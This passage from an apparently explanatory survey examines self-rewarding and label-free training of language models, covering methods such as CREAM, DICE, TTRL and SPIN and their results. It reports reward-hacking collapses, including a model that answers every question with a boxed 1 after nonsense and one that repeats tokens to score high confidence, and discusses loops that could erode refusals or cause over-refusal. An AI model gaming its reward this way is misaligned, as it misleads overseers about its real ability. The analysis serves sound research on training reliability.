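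CREAM instead compares the model with its own past. The current model and the one from the previous round each rank five answers per prompt by implicit reward. Let C be the share of answer pairs that both models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. With m as before, the loss for the best and worst answers is

−C · log σ(m) − (1 − C) · log σ(−m)

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss, and the second is the same loss with the labels reversed. Widening the gap between the answers always lowers the ordinary DPO loss, but the combined loss is lowest when σ(m) = C. With C at 0.92, training stops widening the gap once the model favours the chosen answer with 92% confidence, and with C at 0.5, it teaches the model no preference.

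The table shows SCIR's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and CREAM's average accuracy on five reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. Each method appears below an ordinary self-rewarding loop from the same paper. The loop in the CREAM comparison uses implicit rewards, and the others use written verdicts.

| Model | Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
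| Mistral-7B | Self-rewarding | 10.7% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 10.7% | – | – |
| | SCIR | 10.8% | 14.5% | 18.5% | 24.9% | – | – |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Self-rewarding | 23.5% | 26.7% | 24.8% | 24.0% | – | – |
| | SCIR | 22.1% | 28.8% | 34.8% | 35.0% | – | – |
| Llama 3 | Self-rewarding | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 68.6% |
| | CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 83.7% | 83.1% | 82.7% |

SCIR prevented the decline for as long as the researchers ran it. Mistral-7B was still improving after three rounds, but the stronger Instruct model gained only 0.2 points in the third, so the method may have only postponed the plateau. The researchers also added a length penalty, in the second round for one model and in the third for the other. When they repeated Mistral-7B's last round without it, the win rate was 23.4% instead of 24.9%, so the penalty explains little of that round's gain.

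This push towards agreement, like SERL's reward for consistent verdicts, could entrench a shared error, but there was no sign of that in the RewardBench results. The Instruct model's accuracy on pairs where the two signals agreed rose from round to round under SCIR but fell under ordinary self-rewarding.

The CREAM experiment is the longest of these runs and the clearest case of a fault that appears only in later rounds. Ordinary self-rewarding peaked in the first round and then lost more than 12 points. Its labels must have been making the model worse, since a loop that had only saturated would have levelled off. CREAM peaked in the third round and lost about one point over the next two.

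Two details complicate the explanation for CREAM's success. C is an average over the whole prompt set, so the method softens clear labels as much as doubtful ones. In the first round of self-training, where the comparison is with the starting model's log-probabilities, C averaged only 0.39. At that value, the loss favours the answer the model ranked last. Wang and colleagues call the value acceptable, and accuracy still rose by 1.5 points, but the gain can hardly have come from following the model's own preferences. In later rounds, C was between 0.81 and 0.92, which leaves the loss fairly close to ordinary DPO.

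Stable rankings can't make up for a weak judge. Llama 2 trained with CREAM rose from 49.4% to 50.5% after two rounds. The same model reached 59.4% when training used an outside reward model and the benchmarks' answer labels.

### Changing which answers are compared

The temporal method keeps chosen and rejected answers from becoming too similar by using answers from other stages of training. For each prompt, the current model and the initial model write seven answers each, and the current model scores all fourteen. The current model's highest-scored answer becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scored answer from either model becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the current model scores one of these above the chosen answer, the new answer replaces it. DPO then trains the current model on the updated pairs.

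Chen and colleagues' method, DICE, labels pairs by implicit reward alone, without written verdicts. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and a script subtracts a penalty proportional to length from each answer's implicit reward. The penalty is set so that chosen and rejected answers have about the same length on average. In the first round, it cut the average length difference from 1,031 characters to −21. In the main experiments, the researchers also mixed in preference pairs from the model's original training.

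These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-rewarding | 8.7% | 13.3% | 17.0% | 17.5% | 19.9% |
| | Past answers only | 8.7% | 14.4% | 21.0% | 24.8% | 25.7% |
| | Past and future answers | 8.7% | 20.5% | 27.9% | – | – |
| Zephyr 7B | Written verdicts | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | – | – |
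| | DICE | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B after DPO | Written verdicts | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% | – | – |
| | DICE | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | – | – |

The full temporal method trains the model twice per round, so its two rounds require about as much training as four ordinary ones. (A second table in the paper gives 24.1% for the method's first round instead of 20.5%.) Two rounds are too few to tell whether it avoids saturation. The version that uses only past answers ran for four rounds, and its gains after the first were 6.6, 3.8 and 1.0 points. Past answers therefore seem to raise the level at which performance plateaus, but they don't seem to prevent the plateau.

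This is expected, because the method restores the contrast by adding worse answers and does not change the judge. When Wang and colleagues replaced the model's own judgments with those of an outside 13-billion-parameter judge, both the ordinary loop and the temporal one improved. The method may also introduce a bias that ordinary self-rewarding avoids. The current model compares its own answers with those of an older model, so a preference for its own style could influence the labels.

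DICE's gains also shrank in the second round, and Chen and colleagues report no continuous improvement beyond three rounds. The implicit reward may explain this. If DPO fitted one round's preferences perfectly, the new implicit reward would rank answers just as those preferences did, so the next round would apply the same standard. An imperfect fit changes the standard, but nothing in the loop ensures that it improves. The old preference pairs counteract this by bringing back an outside signal.

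In the first round, most of DICE's advantage came from the length penalty. Zephyr's win rate was 13.3% with neither the penalty nor the old pairs, 18.9% with the penalty alone, 15.9% with the old pairs alone, and 19.0% with both. Doubling the penalty cut the average answer from 2,109 characters to 876 and the win rate from 18.9% to 14.4%. Correcting a bias is therefore effective, but only if developers know which bias to correct and by how much.

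### What the loops do to safety

Yuan and colleagues did not evaluate safety, and the main experiments on these four remedies measure chat quality, knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model still refuses dangerous requests after several rounds of self-training. The self-consistency study includes RewardBench's safety category, but that category tests the model only as a judge. A model might correctly rank a refusal above a harmful answer and still write the harmful answer when asked.

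None of the points in the original five-point rubric, which the temporal method also uses, depends on whether an answer is safe. If a prompt asks for a text message that would trick a pensioner into revealing a bank PIN, a convincing message could earn all five points and a refusal very few. A model with earlier safety training might mark the message down anyway. But if it follows the rubric, DPO will make refusals less likely, and the next round's judge will have the changed weights.

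Developers could measure this the same way as drift, by giving the model the same harmful requests after every round and having a fixed outside grader check the replies. They would also need harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, because a loop could make a model refuse too much as well as too little.

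## What happens when agreement or confidence is the only reward

Training loops based on written verdicts mostly aim to improve chat quality, which has no answer key, so it is hard to tell whether the model has improved or has only learned what a grader scores highly. Mathematics problems are a cleaner test because they have an answer key. Researchers can withhold the key during training, reward the model for agreeing with itself or for being confident, and then use the key to check whether the model improved.

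### Two rewards that a script can compute

Under the majority reward, the model's most common answer becomes the label, even if it gets less than half the votes, and only matching answers earn a point.

A confidence reward depends on the next-token probabilities instead. If the vocabulary had only four tokens, the self-certainty score at one position would be

−¼ · [ log(4p₁) + log(4p₂) + log(4p₃) + log(4p₄) ]

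This reward is 0 when each of four tokens has a probability of 0.25. It is 0.43 when one token has 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each, and 2.08 when one has 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each. Related rewards use entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, or the answer's log-probability divided by its length.

Most of the experiments train with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight answers match the majority, those six score 0.58 and the other two −1.73. Training makes positively scored answers more probable and negatively scored ones less probable. Once all eight agree, every score is zero and the question has no further effect.

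### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a question has two options and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. With five independent samples, the chance of a correct majority is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

For a model that is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives a 32% chance of a correct majority. With 25 samples the gap widens, with chances of about 85% for the more accurate model and 15% for the less accurate one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the chance of a correct majority approaches 100% as the number of samples grows, if each sample is right more than half the time.

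The effect of a majority reward depends on the model's accuracy on each question. A model that averages 60% may be right 90% of the time on some questions and 30% of the time on others, and the reward then improves its accuracy on the first group and reduces it on the second. On questions with many possible answers, lower accuracy can be enough, because a correct answer with 20% of the votes still wins if no wrong answer has more than 10%.

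*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not the answer is right. This is also a form of sharpening, but the reward is based on votes instead of log-probabilities.

### Large gains without an answer key

The best-known experiment trains on the test itself. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, gave models the questions from a benchmark without the answers. For each question, the model wrote 64 answers to determine the label, and the researchers trained it on 32 of them. They then tested it on the same questions. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GPQA is multiple-choice science:

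| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The gains were smallest on GPQA, where most of the models started close to the 25% expected from guessing. On MATH-500, the 7B model improved almost as much as it did when trained on the correct answers. Training on one benchmark also raised its scores on the others, so the model had not just memorised its own votes.

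On AIME, the 7B model's first votes were right for only 37% of the problems. Zuo and colleagues attribute the success to the fact that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct. They use the term "lucky hit" for a correct reward that comes from a wrong vote. For example, if the true answer is 12 and the vote picks 7, a sample that answers 31 correctly gets a reward of 0.

The 92% reward accuracy is only slightly higher than a script would get by giving every answer a reward of 0. The model initially solved about 13% of the problems, so that script would be right about 87% of the time, but it would teach the model nothing. When the vote is wrong, every answer that receives a reward of 1 is wrong, and training makes those answers more probable. The simpler explanation for the model's rise from 12.9% to 40.2% is that voting was right more often than a single sample. A model that always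 gave its initial majority answer would score about 37%, which would account for most of that rise.

This can't explain all the results. On AMC, the 1.5B model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial majority votes. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to labels that improve along with the model.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained on self-certainty alone and tested on problems outside the training set. They used 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with seven answers per problem. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, after training with three different rewards. The last two benchmarks test programming:

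| Benchmark | Untrained | Self-certainty | Majority | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3% | 79.2% | 82.0% | 82.6% |
| MATH-500 | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.3% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| CRUXEval | 23.6% | 41.6% | 29.9% | 34.1% |

A model trained with the majority reward did as well in mathematics as one trained with the answer key. A model trained with self-certainty did slightly worse in mathematics but much better in programming, although it had trained only on mathematics. Zhao and colleagues think this is because self-certainty rewards the whole answer and not just the final result.

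### How much of the gain is mathematics?

The smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. Before training, it produced repetitive text, and training taught it to write usable answers. It is very unlikely to have learned school mathematics from scratch this way.

Something similar probably happened in TTRL. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B probably failed on the easiest problems in MATH-500 mainly because it didn't finish its answers. It solved only 25.9% of them, compared with 36.3% of the medium-difficulty problems, and its answers to them were its longest, averaging 2,339 tokens with a limit of 3,072. After training on the easiest problems, it solved 71.2% of them with an average of 624 tokens.

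Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, counted right answers and properly formatted answers separately. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on a confidence reward and checked its answers to MATH-500:

| Training step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

A benchmark that requires the right format would show a gain of 28 problems by step 20, even though the model was solving two fewer. By step 40, the model had become worse at mathematics. (The paper reports 235 right answers at that step, but its own counts add up to 261.)

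One of their examples shows both stages. Qwen3-1.7B had to find the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1. The untrained model found the correct answer, −13x + 3, but then went back and forth over whether to write it as 3 − 13x until it ran out of space. After 40 steps of training for low entropy, it gave the correct answer and stopped. After 80 steps, it added the terms carelessly and answered −5x + 3. Words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively" had become rarer. The researchers conclude that training first corrects underconfidence and then causes overconfidence.

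### Random rewards can raise scores too

A reward that mainly helps a model finish its answers may not need to contain any information about which answers are right. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test.

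The review describes three competing explanations. One involves clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far a single update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.8 can rise to 0.96. Even random rewards might then strengthen the model's existing habits, including a useful one of reasoning in the style of computer code. Another explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that such training makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. A third group of researchers argues that clipping has too little effect to matter and that strong models from other families also improve.

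The prompt also affects the results. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to formatting, so omitting the usual instruction to put the answer in a box can greatly change the score before training. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be recovery from a bad prompt. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained an OLMo 2 model on strings of random tokens with coin-toss rewards. The results differed sharply when they added an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper argues that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour that some of the random updates then reinforce.

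These findings make the positive results harder to interpret. TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 36.7 points, but the same model gained 21.4 points from random rewards, so its improvement is weak evidence that votes are informative. The two experiments had different set-ups, so the difference between the gains doesn't measure what the votes contributed. TTRL's gains with Llama-based models are better evidence, since random rewards did little for Llama models. Llama 3.1 8B gained 15.1 points, and DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, a reasoning model, went from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024.

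### Where reward and accuracy part

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the majority reward for longer, using 16 problems per step and 32 answers per problem. On separate competition problems, its peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training. With two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained using the answer key.

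The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy rose as fast as it did in training with the answer key until somewhere between steps 400 and 600, then fell sharply. At the same point, the self-reward jumped and the model's probabilities suddenly moved away from those of the starting model. One pass through DAPO takes almost 1,100 steps, so this happened before the model had seen every problem once.

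After 1,200 steps, the model answered every question with a boxed 1, preceded by nonsense that varied from question to question. For example, when asked how many perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" and then the boxed 1.

This collapse is more extreme than settling on one answer to each question. Since the reward depends only on agreement, a model that always answers 1 gets the maximum reward whatever the question is. Solving every problem correctly would get the same reward, but is much harder to learn. Shafayat and colleagues also saw a collapse on DAPO with the larger Qwen3-14B-Base, and on the easier MATH problems after more than two passes.

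A model trained this way can still reason correctly when its final answer is wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model after 846 steps of majority reward on science questions. Asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same with a question about a spinning wheel. The majority vote covers only the final answer, so training did not push the model to stop calculating.

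Confidence rewards fail differently. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained on low entropy repeated a small set of tokens until it reached the length limit. Repetition is easy to predict, so it earns a high reward. Zhang and colleagues' runs declined much earlier than those on DAPO, though each of their steps covered 128 problems. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500:

| Model and reward | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
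|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, self-certainty | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, self-certainty | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, self-certainty | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, token entropy | 59.1% | 72.2% | 72.3% | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, self-certainty | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |

Entropy fell steadily during training, so the models grew more confident even as their accuracy dropped. The experiment in the first row used the same model, training problems and reward as Zhao and colleagues' experiment, but its accuracy peaked below their 61.2% and ended far below where it began. Reported success with this reward therefore depends heavily on when training stops, and perhaps on other settings.

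Qwen3-4B trained on token entropy is an exception on this benchmark, although its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 50.0% to 30.8%. The mathematics model also kept improving. Zhang and colleagues credit its greater knowledge of the subject, but the evidence that its larger version had seen MATH-500 suggests that it may have improved because it had seen the benchmark too.

The chat-trained model in the second row never improved. To find out why, the researchers averaged the weights of the base and chat versions in different proportions. Blends that began with high entropy gained from training, while those that began with low entropy gained little or nothing. Chat training had apparently already taught the model to finish its answers in the right format.

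### Stopping in time

Developers can spot some warning signs without an answer key. On DAPO, self-reward jumped suddenly as accuracy fell. In Zhang and colleagues' worst runs, the updates became extremely large and the answers suddenly got shorter. Developers could also count how many unrelated questions receive the same final answer. None of these signs would reveal a model that is settling on a plausible wrong answer to each question, because the reward then rises just as it does when the model is improving.

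Researchers need some correct answers to detect this. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so this small sample was enough to preserve most of the gain.

They also tried taking all the votes before training and never updating them. A model that answers 1 to everything then earns a reward only where the original vote was 1, which removes the shortcut. Training stayed stable, and accuracy was about as high as with updated votes. This is evidence against the idea that TTRL works because the labels keep improving, at least on these problems.

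Another remedy, which also needs no answer key, was to train only on the one-third of DAPO problems where the votes agreed most. The model did not collapse in three passes, and it did about as well as one trained on the whole set with the answer key. The average reward quickly settled near 0.9, which left little to gain from more agreement. Small test sets may keep TTRL from collapsing in the same way. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon agreed with itself on nearly all of them, and training had almost no further effect.

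Other proposals change the label. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only under strict conditions, because weak majorities amplify noise. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with a tool, so that a popular wrong answer doesn't gain votes from round to round. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that voting discards information, since a 24–23 vote produces the same label as a 47–0 vote, and adds a bonus for rare answers.

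Researchers still lack a general rule for when it is safe to use agreement or confidence as the only reward. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is unsettled when label-free training works, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the field has no formal account of when these pseudo-labels are reliable.

### How much exploration prevents a collapse?

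A bonus for rare answers is a form of exploration, meaning anything in training that keeps a model's answers varied. Developers usually set its strength by trial and error, but Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong it must be to prevent collapse. They call a model collapsed on a question when nearly all its samples give the same answer. This is milder than giving 1 as the final answer to every question, because answers can still differ between questions.

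Their simplest case has one question with n possible answers. The agreement reward for an answer is the chance that another sample matches it, which is just its own probability p. Exploration pulls all the probabilities towards 1/n with strength c. The logit of each answer then changes at the rate

p · (p − S) + c · (1/n − p)

where S is the sum of the squared probabilities, or the average agreement. The first term strengthens popular answers and the second weakens them. If one answer has probability M and the others share the rest equally, the two balance when

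c = n/(n − 1) · M(1 − M)

With ten answers, this leads to three regimes. Below a strength of 0.1, the model always collapses. Above 0.278, its answers always spread out evenly. In between, the outcome depends on where it starts. The table gives the leading answer's final share:

| Strength c | Leader starts at 15% | Leader starts at 30% | Leader starts at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
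| 0.18 | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.30 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

An exploration strength of 0.18 prevents collapse in a model whose leading answer starts at 15%, but it cannot reverse a collapse that has already happened. Exploration needs the most strength when M, the leading answer's share, is one half, because M(1 − M) is largest there. A collapsed model has to pass that point to recover, while a model whose answers stay varied never reaches it. Preventing collapse therefore takes the least exploration early in training.

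The majority reward requires more exploration than the agreement reward. An answer with a 30% share receives about 0.3 under the agreement reward, but it receives 1 under the majority reward whenever it wins the vote. For ten answers and groups of 16 samples, the boundaries for exploration strength are 0.09 and 0.24 with the agreement reward and 0.36 and 0.77 with the majority reward, so a strength that is safe with the agreement reward may be far too weak with the majority reward.

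Free-form answers have no fixed list to spread probability over, so Hwang and Hwang use the bonus for rare answers instead. An answer that appears N times in a group of G gets a bonus of −c · log(N/G), where c sets the bonus's strength. Suppose a group of eight has nearly collapsed, with seven samples giving the same answer. The majority answer gets 1 more in reward than the rare answer, but the rare answer gets c · log 7 more in bonus. The rare answer therefore has the higher total if c is above 1/log 7, or about 0.51.

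The bonus strength needed depends on whether the bonus is added before or after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In this group the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division triples the majority's lead. A bonus added afterwards needs a strength of about 1.55 to reverse a collapse, while 1.38 is enough to prevent one in a model whose answers still vary. In groups of 64, those figures are 1.95 and 0.57. If the bonus is added before the division, the threshold is the same for both.

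The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 128 problems from MATH-500, chosen so that half of the initial majorities were wrong. Without a bonus, the model collapsed on 66–79% of the problems that it had not already settled and still mostly answered in the required format. With a bonus of 0.6 added before the division, it collapsed on fewer than 2%. Adding the same bonus after the division barely helped, and the model collapsed on 62–77%. The test used groups of eight and lasted 200 steps. It did not compare the bonus with other remedies or start from a collapsed model. The evidence that a collapsed model can stay stuck comes from a different small model, which answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter.

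The bonus prevented collapse, but a single sample was correct only 36.5% of the time, compared with 48.1% without the bonus and 35.4% before training. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 samples was 71.0% with the bonus and 56.1% without it. Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration that treats all answers alike cannot change their order for a single question, so it can keep a correct minority answer available but cannot make it the most common one.

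Another method then has to pick that answer out of the samples. When a separate reward model picked the best of 32 samples, accuracy was 56.9% for the model trained with the bonus, 52.6% for the one trained without it, and 60.3% for the untrained model.

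## How much outside judgment the methods still use

Shafayat and colleagues needed about 170 correct answers to stop their training before the model collapsed. The original methods also relied on information from outside the model, although their inventors present them as ways for a model to improve itself. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu and colleagues say their results suggest "the potential for self-improving models without human supervision". The evidence for that potential is weaker to the extent that the improvement came from outside information.

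### What went into each method

| Input | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 2 70B, a base model | Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's finished chat model | Mistral-7B after fine-tuning on Ultrachat200k |
| Seed data | 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 human-filtered verdicts | Human-filtered verdicts from the same source | 50,000 reference answers from an OpenAI model, reused in every round |
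| Prompts | Written by Llama 2-Chat 70B | 20,000, written by Llama 2-Chat 70B | 50,000, from the same dialogues as the references |
| Labels in each round | The model's verdicts | The model's verdicts, and its comparisons of verdicts | The reference answer always wins |
| Checkpoint choice | Claude 2's comparisons | One of ten in each round, for unstated reasons | Two passes over the data in each round |
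| Final grading of answers | GPT-4, answer keys and the researchers | GPT-4 | Answer keys and GPT-4 |

Some of these signals enter once, before the loop starts. They can set the model's standard for a good answer but, unlike signals that return in every round, they can't correct that standard if it changes later.

Self-rewarding training uses human answers and rankings only once, and the rankings account for most of the judge's gain in pairwise accuracy. In both rounds of self-training, Yuan and colleagues also used comparisons by Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, to decide when to stop. They saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights, every 200 training steps, and Claude 2 compared each checkpoint's answers to 253 prompts with those of the previous one. The chosen checkpoint then wrote and judged the answers for the next round, so Claude 2's preferences influenced that round as well.

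Choosing one checkpoint out of ten conveys at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. That is too little to teach a model much, but it is enough to discard the part of a training run that made the model worse. Such a check can still miss some problems. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the answers more than doubled in length while Claude 2 was helping to choose the checkpoints.

Llama 2-Chat's prompts are an outside input, but a prompt alone doesn't indicate which answer is better. Yuan and colleagues used a fixed set of prompts to save time. When they asked M1, M2 and M3 to write prompts instead, all three produced new ones in each of 30 trials, although M2 and M3 often answered them too. Self-rewarding could therefore probably work without Llama 2-Chat's prompts.

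Meta-rewarding starts with more outside help, because Llama 3 8B Instruct had already been through Meta's alignment training, which shaped much of how it judges answers. The researchers also chose which model to keep after each round. They trained for ten passes over the data each time and kept the model from the sixth, fourth, second and second pass, without giving a reason. In the last round, they tried four settings of the length rule. They report the length of the AlpacaEval answers for all four settings but the win rate only for the one they kept, which suggests that they chose it by length. That choice drew on their knowledge that graders overrate long answers, which they would not have learned from the model's own verdicts.

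### Human data that a chatbot wrote

SPIN receives the strongest outside signal of the three because it reuses the reference answers in every round. Chen and colleagues describe their method as "unleashing the full power of human-annotated data", but they also report that the dataset in their experiment, Ultrachat200k, is a selection from UltraChat, a collection of about 1.4 million dialogues produced by OpenAI's Turbo models.

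The disclaimers that the model learned to copy show where the reference answers came from. The answer about Southampton, for example, begins with "I don't have access to current data", which is what a chatbot would say.

Chen and colleagues conclude that SPIN improves a model "without additional human data or feedback from stronger LLMs". This is true in the narrow sense that earlier fine-tuning had already used the same answers. But a 7-billion-parameter model that trains on answers from OpenAI's models is still learning from a stronger teacher, a practice known as distillation. The comparison with DPO on GPT-4's verdicts is therefore between two ways of learning from OpenAI's models. The ceiling they acknowledge is also lower than they suggest, since a model that matched these references perfectly would answer like an OpenAI chatbot of the time, not a human expert.

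### How good does a check have to be?

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Model Collapse* for checking a model's output before training on it. They use "model collapse" to mean any decline below the level of the model that produced the data, which is broader than the collapse to a single answer described earlier. They also calculate how accurate the check must be.

In their simplest setting, a model sorts examples into two classes and gets a share p of the labels wrong. A verifier then keeps or drops each example. It keeps a right label with probability φ (phi) and a wrong one with probability ψ (psi). A share (1 − p)φ of all examples survives with the right label, and a share pψ survives with the wrong one. Right labels outnumber wrong ones among the survivors if (1 − p)φ > pψ, which is the same as

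p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

The right-hand side is called the breakdown point, p*. Feng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a new model trained on the surviving examples becomes as accurate as possible if p is below p* and learns the exact opposite of the truth if p is above it.

Take 1,000 yes-or-no answers from a model that is wrong 70% of the time:

| Verifier | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share right | p* |
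|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 700 | 30% | 0.50 |
| Keeps 90% of right and 30% of wrong answers | 270 | 210 | 56% | 0.75 |
| Keeps 90% of right and 45% of wrong answers | 270 | 315 | 46% | 0.67 |
| Keeps 40% of right and 80% of wrong answers | 120 | 560 | 18% | 0.33 |

The verifier in the second row accepts almost a third of the wrong answers, but its p* of 0.75 is above the error rate of 0.70, so training succeeds. The verifier in the third row is slightly more lenient, and training fails. Only the ratio of ψ to φ matters, so a verifier can reject most of the right answers as long as it rejects wrong ones even more often, although the developer then needs to generate more data.

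The last row shows what can happen when a model judges itself. If the judge shares the actor's false beliefs, it accepts wrong answers more readily than right ones, and filtering is worse than no filtering. The theorem also assumes that the verifier has the same φ and ψ on every example. A language model might judge advice about stains well but misjudge every answer about whether a century year is a leap year, and a good average ratio would hide this.

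Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. They trained it on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of a matrix, which are numbers mathematicians use to describe it. Its answers were within 1% of the correct values 20.2% of the time. At least one of its 50 leading candidates for each matrix was that accurate 60.4% of the time, but the candidate the model rated most probable was that accurate only 19.2% of the time. The transformer could produce much better answers than it usually gave, but log-probability, the self-reward in the sharpening theorems, did not help identify them.

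The researchers then trained new transformers on up to 10 million of the original transformer's answers. Without a verifier, the new models were worse than the original, even with 50 times as much data. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The researchers also tried verifiers that kept every right answer and some of the wrong ones. The new models overtook the original at a p* of about 0.65, where the verifier lets through roughly 54% of the wrong answers.

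Feng and colleagues describe 0.65 as close to the original model's error rate, but its accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate of about 0.80. A verifier weaker than the theory requires therefore still produced an improvement. This may be because wrong eigenvalues can differ from one another, whereas in a two-class problem all wrong labels for an example are the same and reinforce each other.

### An outside judge is not always better

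In a second experiment, on news summaries, a stronger outside model judged poorly. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on one-eighth of a set of 307,000 articles with professional summaries. They had the fine-tuned model write summaries for all the articles, then fine-tuned Llama 2 on a selection of these.

Selecting the machine-written summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones worked best. One-eighth of the machine-written summaries, chosen this way, trained a better model than the full set of professional summaries. Selecting the summaries that Llama 3, which wrote better summaries than Llama 2, found most predictable worked about as well as random selection. When Llama 2 selected the summaries it found most predictable, the new model beat the original.

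The researchers attribute this apparent success of self-judgment to the examples Llama 2 selected. It was choosing among articles as well as summaries, and most of the articles were not in its original training set, so the selection brought in new information. The selection also favoured examples that were easy to learn from. In the eigenvalue task, the model chose among answers to the same question, and self-selection brought no improvement. New prompts can therefore help a model improve, even though a prompt doesn't indicate which answer is better.

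Self-generated data isn't always harmful, even without a verifier. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies this with a game. An opponent secretly picks a language (here, an infinite set of strings) and reveals examples from it one at a time. After each example, a generator produces a string. The generator wins if, from some point on, all its strings are new and belong to the language. For example, after seeing 4, 10 and 26, it might guess that the language is the even numbers and answer 8. In the version with replay, the opponent can also show the generator its own earlier outputs, including wrong ones, without identifying them as its outputs.

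The effect of replay depends on how strong a guarantee the generator needs. If a fixed number of examples is enough for every possible language, replay makes no difference, even to how many examples the generator needs. If the number may depend on which language the opponent picked, a generator can handle some collections of languages without replay but not with it.

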